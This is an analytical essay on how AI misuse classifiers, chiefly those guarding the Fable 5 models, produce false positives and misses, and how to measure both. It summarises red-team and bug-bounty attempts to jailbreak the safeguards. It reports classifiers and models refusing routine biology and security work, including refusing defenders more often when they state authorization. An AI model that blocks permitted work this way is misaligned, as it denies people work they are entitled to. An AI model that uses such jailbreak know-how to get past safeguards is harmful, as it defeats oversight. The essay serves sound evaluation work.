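A classifier that used only short sequences of letters from the request did almost as well after the same training, catching 98.4–99.4%. The wording was therefore enough to separate the requests, and the main model's activations were not revealing a hidden purpose. The original probe's training had not required it to make this distinction. The test may also have been too easy, because a language model wrote the harmless requests and the researchers used fixed templates. Real users word their requests less consistently, and an attacker could copy the wording of an educational request.

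Schwarz found much the same thing with 70 pairs of requests matched by topic and phrasing. In each pair, one request asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. On five open models, probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests caught 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests, but also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

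On XSTest, a standard test for excessive caution, the same probes flagged at most 3 of 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. A developer who relied on that result would have greatly underestimated how much trouble the probes would cause specialists.

The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. However, a harmless request on one topic could score higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23–33%. Other probes trained on the same data flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

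Training on the matched pairs reduced the average error on held-out pairs to 4–11% in the three models Schwarz tested this way. The error of a classifier based only on words and pairs of words fell from 50%, no better than chance, to about 12%. As in the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the text contained most of the information needed, but the classifiers had not learned to use it from their original training data.

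These results justify asking developers for better hard negatives before accepting that false positives are unavoidable. They don't weaken the identical-input argument, because every pair differed in its wording. Schwarz labelled what each request asked for, not what a real person intended or had permission to do. More examples can teach a classifier to distinguish "explain which files this program changed" from "make this program harder to detect", but not to tell which of two people asking "how does this program work?" is a criminal.

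### The case for ignoring stated intent

A user can try to supply the missing facts by writing "I'm a nurse" or "I have permission to test this server". Such claims cost nothing to make, and the classifier usually can't check them. Their value as evidence depends on who makes them:

odds of harm after the claim = odds of harm before × *P*(claim | harmful) / *P*(claim | harmless)

A user's claim to have a legitimate profession should increase suspicion if attackers make it more often than harmless users do, and should change nothing if both make it equally often. Suppose 1,000 people send a request and 20 of them intend harm. All 20 claim a legitimate profession, while only half of the 980 harmless users mention theirs. Of the 510 people who make the claim, 20 are attackers, so the probability of harmful intent rises from 2% to 3.9%.

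A classifier might do well for a while by trusting such claims, because ordinary attackers may not bother to make them. But once attackers learn that a claim lowers the score, they can all add it. Trusting the claim would then give them an easy way around the safeguard, and evidence from older conversations would overstate how reliable the claim is.

In explaining Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. Such a programme could employ real biologists, who would use the right vocabulary and ask sensible questions. If a classifier treated professional language as evidence of good intent, it would be especially likely to allow requests from some of the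 people Anthropic most wants to stop.

The harm can also depend more on the answer than on the person who asked. If a model writes working instructions for a biological weapon, a well-meaning reader may lose them, publish them or pass them to someone else. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse such requests even if the stated purpose is probably true.

This argument is strong when a single miss could kill many people and the text gives no reliable way to identify the attacker. It is much weaker for everyday medicine or routine programming, where a false claim gains an attacker little and ignoring true explanations inconveniences many people.

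Screening severely limits specialists even in the areas where the argument for it is strongest. Anthropic acknowledges that, because it redirects dual-use requests, Fable 5 currently can't be used for professional biology research or drug development. The people who would gain most from its biological abilities therefore can't use them unless they have some other form of access.

Explaining the purpose of a request may even make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that AI models refused cybersecurity defenders more often when the request stated that they had authorization. The paper suggests that an explanation may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them. The paper studied refusals by the main models, so separate classifiers may behave differently.

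The calculation above shows that treating the claim as a warning sign can be rational if attackers make it more often. But doing so penalises honest defenders for giving relevant information. *Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that the delay matters most during a live attack, when defenders have no time to rephrase their requests, and that attackers who use models without safeguards face no such delay.

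How much this comparison matters depends on what the unrestricted models can do. If they are as capable as the restricted one, the safeguards mostly slow down defenders. If the restricted model can find flaws that no other model can, the safeguards also keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic's decision to block only the harder kinds of flaw-finding on Fable 5 follows this reasoning.

### HaloGuard and the meanings of "intent"

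Some developers describe their classifiers as sensitive to intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two open models from the company Astroware that are meant to recognise unsafe intent, not just unsafe vocabulary. Like Anthropic's classifiers, they are trained on examples generated from a written constitution, which in Astroware's case has 2,940 narrow subcategories.

For each harmful subcategory, the developers created a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary. Words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" appear in requests about both committing and investigating arson. Each harmless version takes one of nine legitimate angles, including history, law, journalism and forensic work. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless requests close to a harmful category, and another 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

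The developers also put the same disguises, such as role-play, a research pretext or a claim of authorization, on both harmful and harmless requests. This is meant to stop the classifier from treating the disguise itself as evidence in either direction. Mentioning permission should neither hurt nor help an honest user. In this respect HaloGuard follows the argument for ignoring stated intent, even though it is described as intent-sensitive.

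The harmless examples also leave out operational instructions. A request for a history of arson investigation differs from a request for help starting a fire in both the content requested and the likely purpose, and HaloGuard can learn this difference from the text. But if an arson investigator and an arsonist both ask exactly how an accelerant spreads, HaloGuard's training gives it no way to tell them apart.

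The developers' own results are good but uneven. Across seven English test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9%, compared with 87% for the best other open classifier tested. But in a separate multilingual evaluation, it flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages. A classifier that had learned to recognise intent in general should not vary this much between test sets and languages. The developers also give inconsistent English false positive rates for the larger model, 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

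Whether a classifier has made an error sometimes depends on who decides what counts as harmful. The developers reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent mistakes on the English tests and concluded that 77% of the misses were errors in the test labels. One test had labelled a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. The developers judged all the cases by their own constitution, so other reviewers might disagree, but the review is more credible because they accepted that 97% of the false positives they reviewed were HaloGuard's errors.

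"Intent" can also have little to do with the user's motives. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares a request with an *Intent Profile*, a description of what the agent is for. A non-adversarial request that fits the profile counts as benign. A request for help with biology homework may be out of scope for a travel-booking agent without being malicious. This approach helps keep an agent to its job, and the developer can write the profile in advance. But a thief's ordinary question to the travel-booking agent about a victim's hotel may also fit the profile.

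HaloGuard would offer the pharmacy employee limited help for a simpler reason. It checks the user's prompt before the model responds, but its developers acknowledge that it doesn't validate retrieved documents and that combining these with a safe prompt can make it unsafe.

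## How to measure a classifier's errors

A safety classifier's error rate can be a share of passages, requests, sessions or users, and the same classifier can look excellent or poor depending on which is counted. For example, HaloGuard's 4.3% false positive rate is a share of single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a week of the pharmacy employee's email would cause a flag.

### Passages, requests, sessions and users

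Suppose a classifier scores passages separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one flag in a session that reads *n* harmless passages is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless passages, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false flag in 4.9% of sessions with 50 harmless passages and 18.1% of sessions with 200. A developer could truthfully report one mistake per thousand passages even though almost a fifth of the longer sessions had a false flag.

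Real mistakes are correlated, which lowers these figures. Suppose the 50 passages come from ten documents of five passages each, and the classifier always flags either all five or none. The session then has ten independent chances of a flag instead of fifty, and the probability of at least one flag falls to 1.0%. If the classifier always flags either all fifty passages or none, the probability is 0.1%. The average number of flagged passages per session is 0.05 in every case, so correlation concentrates the same number of flags in fewer sessions. Most people see flags less often as a result, but a toxicologist whose documents all look alarming for the same reason may see them constantly.

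Counting by request gives a different result. The toxicology paper was in the context for three of the employee's four model calls, so one document could produce three flagged requests. Sticky routing instead keeps the count at one, even though she keeps getting weaker answers. The share of answers written by a fallback model would better measure what users lose.

A rate per session also doesn't determine how many users are affected. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of sessions and every user has 20 sessions a month. If the flags fall at random, 64% of users have at least one session flagged that month. If they always fall on the same people, only 5% of users are affected, but all of their sessions are flagged.

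Changes of unit can make progress hard to judge. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, measured as a share of conversations. The later figure of 0.05% is a share of queries, and Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems using refusal rates from the first week after deployment. If conversations averaged ten queries and every refusal fell in a different conversation, 0.05% of queries would be 0.5% of conversations, which is higher than the earlier figure. The 87% drop that Anthropic announced may therefore be partly due to the change of unit.

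### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful sessions are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
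| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about 1%, are correct. Catching the one harmful session that the classifier missed would hardly change this. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless sessions.

Such a classifier can still be worth running. A flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 1%. By the formula given earlier, blocking is justified if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false positive. But a single flag would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

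The same arithmetic applies to F1 scores, which developers often calculate on test sets with a large share of harmful examples. If half the examples are harmful and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then 95% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 95%. In traffic with one harmful session in 10,000, about 0.2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

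Misses are much harder to count than false positives. The classifier in the table misses one harmful session for every million sessions it screens. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a miss. Developers therefore measure misses on attacks they have written or paid for, which aren't a random sample of what real attackers do.

Even when attackers are paid, researchers have to decide which attempts to count. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, presumably to leave out people who weren't seriously attacking. A different cut-off would have changed the number of weaknesses per thousand queries, even though the safeguards were the same.

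### What a perfect test result shows

Suppose a classifier screens 3,000 harmless documents and flags none. Its actual false positive rate could still be close to 0.1%, because a classifier with that rate would flag none of the 3,000 about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 0.1%. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same result: after *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

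If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per passage produces at least one false flag in 4.9% of sessions with 50 passages. To show that fewer than 1% of such sessions would contain a false flag, under the same assumption, a developer would need to test about 15,000 harmless documents without a false flag. The documents would also have to be varied, because testing on 3,000 emails from one hospital mailbox would tell the developer little about the error rate on a law firm's email.

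Small counts make published rates uncertain too. The 0.38 points in Sharma and colleagues' sample represent about 19 conversations, and another sample of the same size could plausibly have given anything from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

### The launch figure of under 5%

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". This figure is the share of all sessions that had a fallback, including any where the fallback was correct. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US misread it as a false positive rate of roughly 5%.

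How close the launch figure is to the false positive rate depends on what counts as a correct flag. If a flag is correct only when the person intended harm, the two are probably close, because with one harmful session in 10,000, correct flags could account for at most 0.01 percentage points of the launch figure. But if a flag is correct whenever the policy calls for one, correct flags could make up most of the figure, because Anthropic launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

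The figure is also an average over very different people. Suppose biologists and security workers account for 3% of sessions and see a flag in 90% of them, while everyone else sees one in 1%. The average is then 3.7%, which is under 5%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the launch post. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US reported far more blocks than the supposed 5%, and said that terms central to routine defence, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for known software flaws), often triggered the fallback. That report and the average could both be accurate.

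The launch post doesn't define a session either. A session might be one question about a recipe or a coding agent working overnight, and the classifiers have many more chances to fire in the longer one.

The rate also changes with the mix of questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. That figure depends on the exam's mix of subjects as much as on the classifier. Anthropic could have made the launch figure far more useful by giving it separately for biology, security and everything else, along with the number of sessions in each group.

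### What a fall in fallbacks shows

Anthropic's later announcements mostly report how much interventions fell. That figure alone doesn't show whether a classifier became more accurate. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 sessions, of which 950 are harmless and 50 harmful, and misses another 10 harmful ones. After an update, it flags 400, a 60% reduction. If those are 350 harmless sessions and the same 50 harmful ones, the classifier has improved a lot. If they are 380 harmless and 20 harmful, the developer has mainly made it more permissive, and it now catches a third of the harmful sessions instead of five-sixths.

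Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first describes the improvement in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as 60% fewer false positives, and later as around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. The two figures would match only if correct blocks had fallen by the same proportion as false positives, or if almost all interventions had been false positives to begin with. The post also attributes part of the change to a new policy that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Requests that the old policy prohibited now go through, which helps defenders but doesn't make the classifier better at telling them from attackers.

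The wording of the biology figure also changed. In August the 85% reduction applied to biology-related fallbacks in general, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A reader could reasonably take the August figure as covering all biology-related fallbacks, correct or not, and the September figure as measuring false positives.

Fallbacks can also become less frequent because users change their behavior. People who get blocked may give up on the model or learn to avoid certain words, and vetted researchers may move to a version with looser safeguards. To rule this out, a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same saved requests. The developer should also run both on a fixed set of harmful requests and publish how many each one caught. That wouldn't measure the miss rate in ordinary traffic, but it would distinguish the two updates in the example.

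For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two organisations to attack the cyber safeguards and the security company Gray Swan to test them automatically, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is some reassurance that the reduction didn't create a major weakness, but the tests didn't count the harmful requests caught before and after it.

### What users reported in June 2026

Complaints began within a day of the launch. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said that the model rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, "Even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Her example is central to this question because somebody else wrote the blog post. It's also hard to tell whether the rejection was an error, since Palmiotti works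 on offensive research and the posts she reads may well contain working attack code.

Others reported that the safeguards flagged ordinary defensive work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed his routine incident response and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8. Another veteran, Matt Suiche, found that even asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The categories Anthropic published in July list secure coding and incident response as benign, so by its own standard these cases would be false positives.

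The reports about biology were similar. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes an immunologist's complaint about the word "cancer" and a request to let people use the model on lab management software unrelated to research. Claburn also reports more from Mike Famulare, the disease modeller whose Claude Code sessions kept switching models. Famulare wrote that this happened on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!" and no project files were in the context. If he was right about the context, his project files can't have triggered the switch. Something else attached to his account might have, or the classifier might have made a mistake.

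These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through, and people rarely post about the ones that do. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users worldwide. If 1% of the lower number had one bad experience, 180,000 people would have something to post. Some complaints also appear more than once, as Palmiotti's does in at least two of these outlets.

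Reports also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and got a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

Individual reports of errors are useful as evidence that a kind of mistake exists and as a source of test cases. A developer who claims that a classifier doesn't flag everyday greetings needs to explain Famulare's report, even if the error happened to only one person.

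### A small test with a denominator

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report apparently from around the launch, counted the questions that went through. It took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and put each one to Fable 5 in a separate Claude Code run, telling it to reply with only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 got the same questions in the same way and answered them all.

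| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to recover their energy supply after intense exercise. The standing instructions that Claude Code adds to every request can't have caused the blocks, because they also accompanied 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, none of which were flagged.

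The overall rate of 36% (43 of 120) means little because it depends on which subjects the tester picked. Without the three unrelated subjects, it is 57%. The rates for individual subjects are more informative, but each is based on only 15 questions. If the true block rates for school biology and virology were equal, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would still occur about one time in ten. The zero for computer security is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, but it does suggest that the cyber classifier was less sensitive to textbook questions than the biology classifier. That would fit the complaints from security workers if those complaints involved code, logs or detailed reports.

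Judging by the models it used, the test also ran before the August retraining, so it measured a classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. All 120 questions were short. The result is good evidence that the classifier over-blocked school biology at launch, but it is almost no evidence of how the classifier handles mailboxes.

### Who decides whether a flag was wrong

To count a classifier's errors, people, usually called annotators, first label each example with the right verdict. They normally see the same text as the classifier, so, like the classifier, they can't tell a hired penetration tester from an intruder who writes the same request. Even if three annotators agree and a classifier matches their labels perfectly, it may still be wrong about the people who wrote the requests.

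Labels often depend on an assumption about who is asking. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of prompts and answers about finance, medicine and law. One of its harmful examples asks how to give a patient an enema using solutions made for intravenous feeding. According to the explanation for the label, this isn't standard practice and could injure the patient if an untrained person did it. A hospital nurse with an unusual order from a doctor might send the same question. Another example, about profiting from differences between bookmakers' odds, has the label "harmful" although the explanation includes the caveat that the practice isn't always illegal.

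Three language models from different companies assigned these labels. Each had to write out its reasoning, and the researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same one of 14 categories. This removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. Such filtering is sensible for training data, but filtering a test set this way would understate the classifier's error rate. If a classifier gets 5% of clear cases and half of ambiguous ones wrong, its measured error rate is 5% with the ambiguous 4.8% removed and about 7.2% with them included. Users are also most likely to complain about the ambiguous cases.

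Another classifier can supply the labels, but then any harm that both classifiers miss is not counted. The 78% figure for the hidden assessments that Claude writes after conversations has this limitation, because it was measured against a more expensive classifier's flags.

Investigating a flagged request can reveal facts that annotators lack. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that Anthropic's biology classifiers flagged in May 2026. The user wanted a draft grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic learned that the user was affiliated with a military research institute and had used VPNs (services that disguise a connection's origin) to reach less restricted models after a refusal. These facts made the flag look much more justified than the grant application alone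 would have. Still, Anthropic didn't name the scientists in its cases, partly because naming them might jeopardise legitimate research.

However, most investigations start with a flag. They can show whether a doubtful flag was correct, but they reveal little about harmful requests that nothing flagged. A developer who labels only investigated cases will better estimate how many flags are correct, but not how many harmful requests the classifier misses.

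### Counting intended and unintended blocks separately

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether deliberate blocks inside the safety margin count as false positives. The August post on biology counts them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 seems to exclude them, since it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The card describes a wider cyber safety margin, chosen because the model is more capable, and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Under the card's definition, both can be true even if harmless users are blocked no less often.

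The definition also affects bills, because Anthropic considers false positive rates when it decides which categories of refusal to charge for.

Developers should publish two rates for harmless requests: the share they blocked on purpose, as part of the margin, and the share they blocked by mistake. Suppose people send 10,000 harmless biology requests, and the classifier blocks 450 inside the margin and 150 by mistake. The rates are 4.5% and 1.5%, for a total of 6%. If the next version halves the mistakes to 75 but blocks 525 requests inside a wider margin, the developer can announce a 50% fall in false positives even though the classifier still blocks 6% of harmless requests. With both rates, engineers and users can see that the classifier makes fewer mistakes and that the wider margin cancels the gain.

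Margin blocks are easy to separate from mistakes if the developer created the margin by lowering the threshold. In the earlier example, where disguised attacks led the developer to choose a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are margin blocks, and those that score above 0.7 are mistakes. If the developer created the margin through the training labels, there is no second threshold, so somebody has to label each test example in advance as "allow", "margin" or "block".

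Annotators can't label individual requests in the low-risk dual-use category of Anthropic's cyber policy as correctly or wrongly blocked, because the company hasn't specified which of these requests it means to block. They can only check whether the classifier blocks about the fraction Anthropic intended, and Anthropic would first have to publish that fraction.

### What the test sets contain

Most public tests of over-blocking consist of short prompts, like the XSTest questions that made Schwarz's probes look much more accurate than they were.

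Choi and colleagues built their dataset mainly to address the opposite problem, harmful requests that get past a classifier because of technical vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the assumed value of an asset, and a general classifier may not flag a request to hide one. The researchers collected 2,646 specialised terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them, and turned Wikipedia articles into harmless prompts. The full dataset has 58,928 labelled prompts, including a test set of 2,275 annotated by experts in the three fields. On this test, their own classifier beat WildGuard, an established open classifier, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. The dataset improves on tests without specialist vocabulary, but its examples are still single prompts and answers, so it gives little information about how a classifier would handle a 200-page case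 file uploaded by a lawyer.

Researchers have begun to test longer inputs, though no experiment in this table measures how often a misuse classifier flags harmless work on an alarming document:

| Test | Number of examples | What the classifier or probe received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 harmless | Short questions |
| Choi and colleagues' expert test | 2,275, harmful and harmless | Single prompts and responses |
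| Schwarz | 70 harmful, 70 harmless | Matched requests |
| Nawal and colleagues | 296 harmful, 296 harmless | Requests with a web address, before the agent opened the page |
| She and colleagues | 6,795 harmful, 1,569 harmless | Questions, alone and with encyclopaedia passages |
| Chu and colleagues | 94 harmful | Hate speech, alone and inside long news text |
| Xiao | 192 harmless per model | Email replies, checked for copied text |

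The pharmacy employee's situation, a harmless request about a mailbox with one frightening attachment, falls between all of them.

The gap has practical causes. A short question is quick to write and easy to share, while a real mailbox is private and takes hours to label. Long inputs also take more compute to run. But Fable 5's classifiers score everything the model reads, so a low false positive rate on short questions reflects only a small part of what they screen.

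### What outside testers examined

Outside organisations have put a lot of effort into attacking Fable 5's cyber safeguards. SC Media summarises the tests that Anthropic reported at the launch:

| Tester | What they tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
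| 10a Labs | 20 hours on creating ransomware | Unsuccessful |
| Unnamed partner | Single harmful requests, with 30 public jailbreak techniques | The model complied with none |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days, against an earlier version of the safeguards | Exploited one flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI | About two days, against the launch version | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, then for some multi-step actions; no complete long attack |

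A *universal* jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. UK AISI cautioned that its results were interim. It also cautioned that the time it needed doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during the test.

The results are fairly good evidence that breaking the safeguards took skill and time. In Anthropic's own automated test, attacks on mostly simple tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

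These tests all measured whether an attacker could get harmful output from the model. SC Media describes no test of how often the safeguards blocked harmless work, and a classifier that blocked every request would have done perfectly on all the tests it does describe. The government researchers who tested the safeguards in June also evaluated protection against misuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about the general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. These rates do not cover the cyber and biology classifiers.

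Outside testers could use the same access to examine both kinds of error. A bug bounty might also pay for harmless requests that the classifier blocks, with a higher reward for kinds of work the developer hasn't seen before. The bounty would collect hard negatives but wouldn't measure how often the classifier makes errors, because participants would search for failures. To measure that rate, testers have to choose the examples before they know the classifier's verdicts.

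### A test that varies the document, its origin and the operation

To find out what a classifier responds to, testers can change three things independently:

| What changes | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| Document | An ordinary business report; a legitimate text with alarming content, such as a toxicology paper; a text with usable harmful instructions |
| Origin | Pasted by the user; uploaded as a file; received through a mailbox connector; returned by a web search |
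| Operation | Summarise it; list the names and dates; explain the method; turn it into step-by-step instructions |

Testing all 48 combinations of document kind, origin and operation, with 300 documents of each kind, takes 900 documents and 14,400 runs, because each document is tested with every origin and operation. The same toxicology paper appears as pasted text, a file, an email attachment and a search result, so any difference between those runs can't come from the paper. Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point would need fewer runs, but it could miss a problem that occurs only in combination, such as handling summaries of uploaded files well but summaries of web pages badly.

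Before the first run, the developer should label each document and operation as "allow", "margin" or "block", so that the results show the intended and unintended rates separately. Outside testers can assign these labels from a published policy if it is specific enough. The texts with harmful instructions are used to measure misses in the same test. Testers would need to keep these texts under controlled conditions and publish only the counts.

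The pattern of flags would help show what the classifier is reacting to, even without access to the classifier. If it flags toxicology papers equally often for all four operations, it is probably reacting to the topic. If it allows lists of names and dates but blocks step-by-step instructions, it is responding to what the user asked for. A difference by origin would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might be using labels that show where text came from or reacting to the formatting of emails and search results.

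Surrounding text can change a classifier's verdict, so the amount of ordinary text around each document should be the same for all four origins. Otherwise a mailbox would differ from a pasted paragraph in length as well as source. A smaller follow-up test could vary the length. Each run also needs a new session with no saved memory, because sticky routing could otherwise send it to the fallback model before a classifier has scored anything. Testers should turn fallback off and record the refusal category, which distinguishes a classifier's block from a refusal the main model wrote.

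Three hundred documents give a useful but imprecise estimate. If the classifier flags none of the 300 in some combination, the true rate is probably below 1%. If it flags 15, the rate is between about 3% and 8%. Running more operations on each document wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the sixteen runs on each document aren't independent.

Testers can't calculate the error rate for a whole week of email from the rate for single documents unless they know how the classifier's mistakes are correlated. A more reliable method is to test complete mailboxes as well, some ordinary and some with one alarming attachment, and count how many produce at least one flag. Volunteers could donate old mailboxes with the private details replaced, or testers could assemble artificial ones, which are easier to share but probably tidier than real mail.

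At Opus 5.5's input price, the 14,400 runs would cost about $1,150, plus the cost of answers, if the average run has 20,000 tokens of input (288 million in total). Collecting and labelling the documents would cost far more, but testers can reuse them. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers in June, August and September 2026, and testers would want to run the same documents after every such change. They would also want to keep some of the documents unpublished so that no developer can train on them.

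## Ways to supply the missing context

Anthropic and OpenAI run *trusted access* programmes, which vet users in advance and then loosen the safeguards for those who pass. Vetting can establish facts that a classifier can't reliably infer from text. For example, an attacker can claim in an email to work in a hospital's pharmacy, but the hospital can confirm whether someone does.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them are attackers. Suppose they all apply, and the programme admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers. The admitted group then has 882 honest users and one attacker, so the probability of harmful intent falls from 2% to about 0.1%. That is below the 1% threshold from the cost example, so the system should now allow the request from this group. However, 19 of the 117 people who weren't admitted are attackers, or 16%, so the 98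 honest people among them look more suspicious than before. This side effect is smaller in practice because many honest people never apply.

### Anthropic's programme for security workers

Anthropic used to offer security workers a single level of looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 it merged this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the more capable Claude Mythos models. The combined programme has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who qualifies for each tier, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* describes the identity and login checks.

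| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Vetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity check; an answer within a few days |
| Red Team Access | Security testing firms, and company or government teams that attack their own systems to test them | The same, plus authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Company check, phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials; a few weeks |
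| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control | Has the fewest cyber blocks | Joint review by Anthropic and the US government |

Red Team users still can't deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. Customers on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply only for Defense Access, while Enterprise and API customers can apply for any tier. A freelance penetration tester therefore can't get the tier meant for penetration testing, even with signed contracts, unless she works through an organisation.

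Anthropic tested the tiers with Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber operations, making five attempts at each. Without programme access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) compares this with the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards.

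On these tasks, the Red Team classifiers offered no protection, so safety depended on admitting the right people and watching what they did. The 46 blocks under Defense Access are a success, because that tier isn't meant for attacks. But the test didn't include the work defenders do, so it doesn't measure how much less often the classifiers interrupt an incident responder.

Approved users still run into mistaken blocks. In a September email that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) said that a block on work covered by an approval might be a false positive, and offered a form for reporting it. Approval itself can be quick. Claude blocked one researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon, according to AppSec Santa (2026). But that was under the older programme, and a defender facing a live attack can't count on a same-day answer.

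The potential benefit is large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The partners reported these figures themselves, and there is no count of how many they would have found with the public models. By October, vendors had released about 9,300 patches for a total of roughly 135,000 flaws, so they aren't yet fixing flaws as fast as they are found.

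### Programmes for biologists, and OpenAI's equivalents

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, described it as invite-only in September, but by November researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme is for organisations that do life sciences research and covers their internal research and development. A hospital pharmacy that only treats patients might not qualify, and an employee who opens one toxicology paper a month would have little reason to ask her employer to apply.

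Similarly, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. For security workers, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, which has three levels according to the AI-written news site The Machine Herald (2026). In April, it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders.

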